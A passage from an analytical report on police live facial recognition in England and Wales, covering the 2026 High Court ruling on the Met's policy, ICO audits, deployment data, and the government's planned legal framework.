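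Its statistician analysed the Met's first eight months under the new policy. In 130 deployments, the cameras scanned about 1.7 million faces, or about 13,000 per deployment, against watchlists averaging 15,537 people. On average, police identified 0.06% of the people on the list, or roughly nine per deployment. The court did not have to decide whether nine identifications justify 13,000 scans, because that is a question of proportionality.

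The Commission also asked the judges to treat LFR as more intrusive than the Court of Appeal had in 2020, because technology had advanced and police were now processing so many people's data. A more intrusive power needs more precise rules, so accepting this argument could have changed the result. On the evidence before them, Holgate and Farbey were not persuaded that anything important had changed since *Bridges*.

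### What the ruling means for the College's guidance

The court dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. It upheld the policy because of the limits the Met had written into it, and did not rely on the College's guidance. The judges mentioned the College only once, in a list of organisations the Commission had worked with.

The ruling therefore shows that a force can meet the legal standard without a dedicated Act. Another force could copy the Met's rules with some confidence, but one that used the College's wider categories for witnesses and associates could not rely on the ruling in the same way. It might still win a legal challenge, since the College requires written reasons for adding such people to a watchlist and the test of arbitrariness is not strict.

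In *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, Page (2026) also warns against reading too much into the result. The court did not decide whether the Met's use of LFR was necessary. The claimants suggested that police might use it disproportionately in areas where many people from ethnic minorities live, but barely developed the point, which Page calls a missed opportunity. The claimants also noticed that some watchlists were exactly the same size, which suggested that the Met had used the same list in different places. The judges agreed that this might have happened, but said it concerned how officers applied the policy rather than whether the policy was lawful.

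The judges also declined to consider permanent cameras, including those already installed in Croydon, because they would have had to speculate about the consequences. Two months later, the Met announced that it would put dozens of fixed cameras on street furniture in central London by the end of the year (Foot, 2026, *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition*). Liberty's director, Akiko Hart, said the force should pause its use of LFR until the government's promised law was in place.

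Thompson has said he will seek to appeal, and Big Brother Watch is raising money to support him. Even if he won, the Court of Appeal could require the Met only to tighten its policy, an option it left open to South Wales Police in 2020.

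## How the guidance has worked in practice and the move to legislation

The High Court judged one force's policy in 2026. The College of Policing wrote its guidance for every force in England and Wales, but audits and the current commissioner's observations suggest that it has only partly got forces working to the same standards.

### How far LFR has spread

The Met made 1.7 million scans in the eight months to May 2025, more than three times as many as South Wales Police may have made in 2017 and 2018 combined. Thirteen forces were using the technology by November 2025. *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*, by the civil liberties group Statewatch, lists at least 14.

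In January 2026 the Home Office said it would pay for 40 more LFR vans, which would bring the total to 50, enough for at least one per force. It described the aim as "a nationally coordinated LFR capability" against violent and sexual offenders in high-crime areas. Police are now building a national programme of a kind the judges in *Bridges* did not assess.

The College asks forces to publish a register of their deployments. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) has entries for these five days:

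| Date | Place | Watchlist | Faces seen | Alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 December 2025 | City centre | 9,290 | 21,818 | 14 | 6 |
| 29 December 2025 | City centre | 8,684 | 34,400 | 11 | 3 |
| 5 January 2026 | City centre | 9,340 | 7,397 | 8 | 3 |
| 9 January 2026 | City centre | 9,361 | 10,103 | 7 | 1 |
| 14 January 2026 | Airport | 9,169 | 12,113 | 2 | 1 |

The force recorded no false alerts on any of these days. It made 14 arrests from nearly 86,000 faces scanned, or about one arrest for every 6,100 faces. Another 14 alerts, about a third of the total, led to no action.

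The watchlists were also very similar in size, even when the cameras moved from the city centre to the airport, though this doesn't prove that the force reused one list. A list of 9,000 people makes the College's location test easy to pass, because officers only need grounds to expect at least one person on it to turn up.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute's analysis

In May 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which had commissioned the Ryder Review, compared what *Bridges* required with the College's guidance and the Met's policy. The institute concluded that the guidance and policy covered "some but not all of the mandatory practices" in the ruling, according to Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace Institute questions legality of facial recognition in UK*. It thought this left the lawfulness of LFR unclear, particularly for newer methods such as permanent cameras.

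The word "mandatory" is open to question, because the Court of Appeal was ruling on one force's documents and did not set out a list of requirements for other forces. Still, the College's guidance is weak on three points that mattered to the judges. It leaves the deletion of unmatched faces and limits on locations largely to each force's own policy, and the College cannot compel forces to follow the guidance.

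Eleven months later, the High Court resolved part of the institute's doubt by finding the Met's policy lawful, but it left the question of permanent cameras open.

In a passage that Computer Weekly quoted, the institute also called police LFR "the most highly governed biometrics application in the UK" but said that it still lacked a sufficient legal framework and that other uses, especially by private companies, had even weaker oversight. *Biometric Technologies*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, quotes the institute's complaint about a "fragmented patchwork" of voluntary guidance, principles and standards. The institute wanted one law, enforced by an independent regulator, to cover police, businesses and software that tries to infer people's emotions.

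### What the data protection regulator found

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, which covers police use of facial recognition. It supported the claimant in *Bridges*, as a spokesperson told Computer Weekly, and has since audited five forces.

In August 2025 the ICO (2025) gave South Wales and Gwent police, the first forces it assessed, a "high" assurance rating, but warned that this did not amount to approval for other forces. South Wales had lost *Bridges*, so it had had both reason and time to improve its procedures.

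ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports on Essex and Leicestershire. Both forces received a "reasonable" rating, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*. Leicestershire was not using LFR at the time, so the auditors examined its retrospective facial recognition, which compares a recorded image with a database. The fifth force was apparently West Yorkshire, which agreed to an audit listed in ICO's *West Yorkshire Police* (2026).

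The ICO drew its findings together on 18 August 2026 in a report called *Facial recognition in law enforcement*. Forces had met its standards in some areas, but compliance "remains inconsistent overall", according to Winson, in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. The ICO wanted:

- clearer senior oversight, and better training so that staff understood their responsibilities;
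- proper records of what personal information forces used, where it came from and who received it;
- checks on accuracy, and steps to reduce unfairness or bias;
- for retrospective searches, images from appropriate sources that forces did not keep for too long.

Muncaster (2026) reported in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* that live use complied better than retrospective use. The ICO made 107 recommendations across the five forces, which accepted all of them at least in part. Some concerned best practice, so the total is not a count of legal breaches.

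The auditors were checking compliance with data protection law, not with the College's guidance. But the College also expects forces to train their staff and test for accuracy and bias. When the ICO published its first audits, the College had been telling forces this for more than three years, and some were still not doing these things well enough. Five forces are too few to show how common the problem is. It could grow, though, because more forces were adopting LFR with no experience of using it in public places, according to the ICO's deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney.

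William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, wrote in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) of "differences in practice between police forces" at deployments he had recently observed. He gave no examples, and the College's guidance allows some variation.

### Essex Police's pause

Essex Police used software from Corsight, whose chief executive had praised the College's guidance in 2022. The force listed 77 deployments, the last on 26 August 2025. It stopped after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, and had not resumed when the ICO's auditors arrived that November.

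Big Brother Watch said that Essex had scanned 2.5 million people by then and appeared to have taken the company's claims "at face value", using a system it had not tested. The group had warned about this almost a year earlier. If Big Brother Watch is right, Essex ignored one of the College's more specific instructions, to test a supplier's claims about accuracy for different groups.

Biometric Update reported that tests of the software found no statistically significant effect of gender or ethnicity. At one setting, the software correctly recognised 94% of Black men and 86% of white men. If that gap is real, police would be more likely to catch a wanted Black man than a wanted white man who walked past the same camera. A force that counted only false alerts would miss this kind of bias.

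Essex deserves some credit for stopping. But the people it had already scanned could not benefit from checks that came afterwards.

### What the police say LFR has achieved

Supporters of LFR point to the arrests it has led to. A Met pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests from October 2025 to March 2026, almost one a day. The Home Office said those arrested included suspects wanted for rape, kidnap and sexual assault. The Met also reported that crime in the area was 10.5% lower than in the previous year, and that offences linked to violence against women and girls were down 21%.

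The arrests are the stronger evidence, because police can trace each one to an alert, although an arrest is not a conviction.

The fall in crime is harder to interpret. Comparing an area with itself a year earlier helps to allow for the seasons and shows whether recorded crime fell, but not why. The Home Office gave no figures for a similar area without cameras. If crime had also fallen by 8% in such areas, only about 2.5 percentage points of Croydon's fall could be attributed to the cameras.

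Crime may have fallen for other reasons even if Croydon did better than comparable places. LFR needs officers nearby to respond to alerts, and their presence may deter crime even without a camera running. If police chose the area after an unusually bad year, crime would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. Offenders may also have moved to nearby streets. A stronger study would compare Croydon with several similar town centres and look for rises in crime around the pilot area.

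At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police also used live facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders. They arrested seven for breaching court orders or the rules on notifying police of their details, and found no such breach by the other 79. The Home Office presented this use of the technology as helping to manage offenders in the community.

### The consultation

The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) ran from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. The government promised a response within 12 weeks but took almost 38. Meanwhile, the High Court upheld the Met's policy and the ICO published its findings.

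The Home Office consultation received 1,261 completed online responses and 588 by email, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). The Home Office did not treat these responses as representative of the public. It also drew on a representative survey of 3,920 adults in England and Wales and held separate discussions with under-represented groups. From this evidence, it concluded that the public supported a specific law but disagreed about what it should contain.

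In *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation*, Webster (2026) told ministers that the framework needed a "meaningful regulatory regime". He wanted an overseer with powers to audit and inspect forces and make them comply. He also feared that police work could be reduced to "the automated execution of algorithmic outputs" (quoted in The Stack), and wanted the law to protect human judgement. The College already tells an operator to review every alert, but Webster worried that officers might stop exercising judgement once they were used to the software being right.

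The ICO (2026) told the Home Office that it was adding LFR case studies and checklists to its own guidance. This may help forces, but it also gives them another document to reconcile with the College's guidance and the Surveillance Camera Code. Webster has called the current arrangements "cluttered".

Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) cited news reports that facial recognition had mistaken a man for a wanted person and that police had used it at the Cenotaph and the British Grand Prix. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reported that digital rights groups sent the Home Office a joint letter in June 2026 setting out the "minimum, necessary" human rights protections for the new law.

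Big Brother Watch's comments on Essex suggest that campaigners can ask for minimum protections while still supporting the ban that rights groups sought in 2021. The group said LFR for general surveillance had no place in a democracy, but that if police were going to use it, the public should at least expect it not to discriminate. Liberty took a similar line when it asked the Met to pause until the new law was in place.

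Some academics supported police use under tighter law. In *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, Gikay (2026), a law lecturer at Brunel University of London, proposed an Act with general rules, oversight and the main safeguards. Detailed rules for particular technologies would go in secondary legislation, which ministers can change more quickly. Gikay argued that this would let the law keep up with the technology.

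### What the government plans to do

The government chose a similar structure. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, it promised a law giving specific powers and duties to police and other public bodies that use biometrics, facial recognition and similar technologies. A new independent body would take over and expand the work of the existing overseers. A statutory code of practice would contain more detailed rules.

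| Issue | College's guidance | Government's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Forces may depart from it with a good reason | An Act, and a code that forces "must abide by" |
| When police may use LFR | Reasonable grounds to suspect someone on the watchlist will be there | Officers believe wanted people could be in the area |
| Bias | Forces test suppliers' claims | Rigorous and independent testing |
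| Enforcement | The College cannot compel a force | The new body could seek a court injunction |
| Businesses | Not covered | A separate statutory code |

The enforcement power would be the clearest change. In extreme cases, the new body could ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop a force from using the technology, but it could not impose one itself. Members of the public would no longer have to bring every challenge themselves, as Edward Bridges did.

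The plan is in one way looser than the College's guidance on when police may use LFR. The College asks for grounds to suspect that someone on the watchlist *will* be at the location, while the Home Office's announcement refers to officers believing that wanted people *could* be there. With thousands of names on a watchlist, officers could meet the second test in almost any busy place. The announcement is only a press release, however, and the Bill may be more exact.

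The promise on bias also depends on what counts as "independent". The Home Office said it had "independently tested" a new algorithm for retrospective searches and found it free of bias, but the department also pays for and promotes police facial recognition. If it can act as its own independent tester, the safeguard is much weaker than it sounds. This matters because a report the Home Office published in December 2025 found that police software for retrospective searches was more likely, in limited circumstances, to wrongly include some demographic groups in its results.

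### Reactions and open questions

Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, said in the Home Office's announcement that LFR could catch many more criminals if there were proper safeguards and a human made the final decision. The trade body techUK said its members supported clear and consistent regulation. TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws* reported that civil liberties groups still called the technology "intrusive" and "indiscriminate". The government's plan would regulate the scanning of crowds, whereas the European Union's AI Act largely prohibits police from using LFR in public.

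Webster welcomed the plan, including its reach beyond the police and the powers the new body would have to make forces comply. He also wanted Parliament to be able to add new technologies later, since he expects facial recognition to spread into existing camera networks, body-worn cameras and drones.

But he listed seven questions that the government had not answered, including which safeguards would be in the Act and which in the code. If the Act only creates a regulator and leaves watchlists and locations to a code, Parliament will have authorised LFR without settling the "who" and "where" questions from *Bridges*.

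Webster also asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, and who would decide whether a particular use was effective and acceptable. The Croydon figures show why someone has to decide what evidence would justify permanent cameras, since a fall in crime with no comparison area is a poor basis for installing them.

He also asked how oversight would work in practice, where national technical standards would come from, how anyone would enforce the rules on businesses and whether the new body would have enough money. Its resources could determine how effective its enforcement power is. The ICO took about a year to report on five forces, and the government is paying for enough vans to equip every force.

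### The Police Reform Bill and the College's guidance

The government intends to put the framework in its Police Reform Bill. When Webster published his statement on 17 November 2026, ministers had not yet laid the Bill before Parliament. Until new rules take effect, forces will go on using LFR under existing law, the College's guidance and their own policies.

Neither the Home Office's announcement nor Webster's statement mentions what will happen to that guidance. A statutory code would outrank it, so the College would have to remove anything that conflicted. It could still give practical advice, such as how to train operators or where to place signs. The rules on watchlists are more likely to conflict. If the Act allows police to use LFR only to find "wanted people", as the announcement implies, the College could no longer advise forces that they may sometimes put victims and witnesses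 on watchlists.
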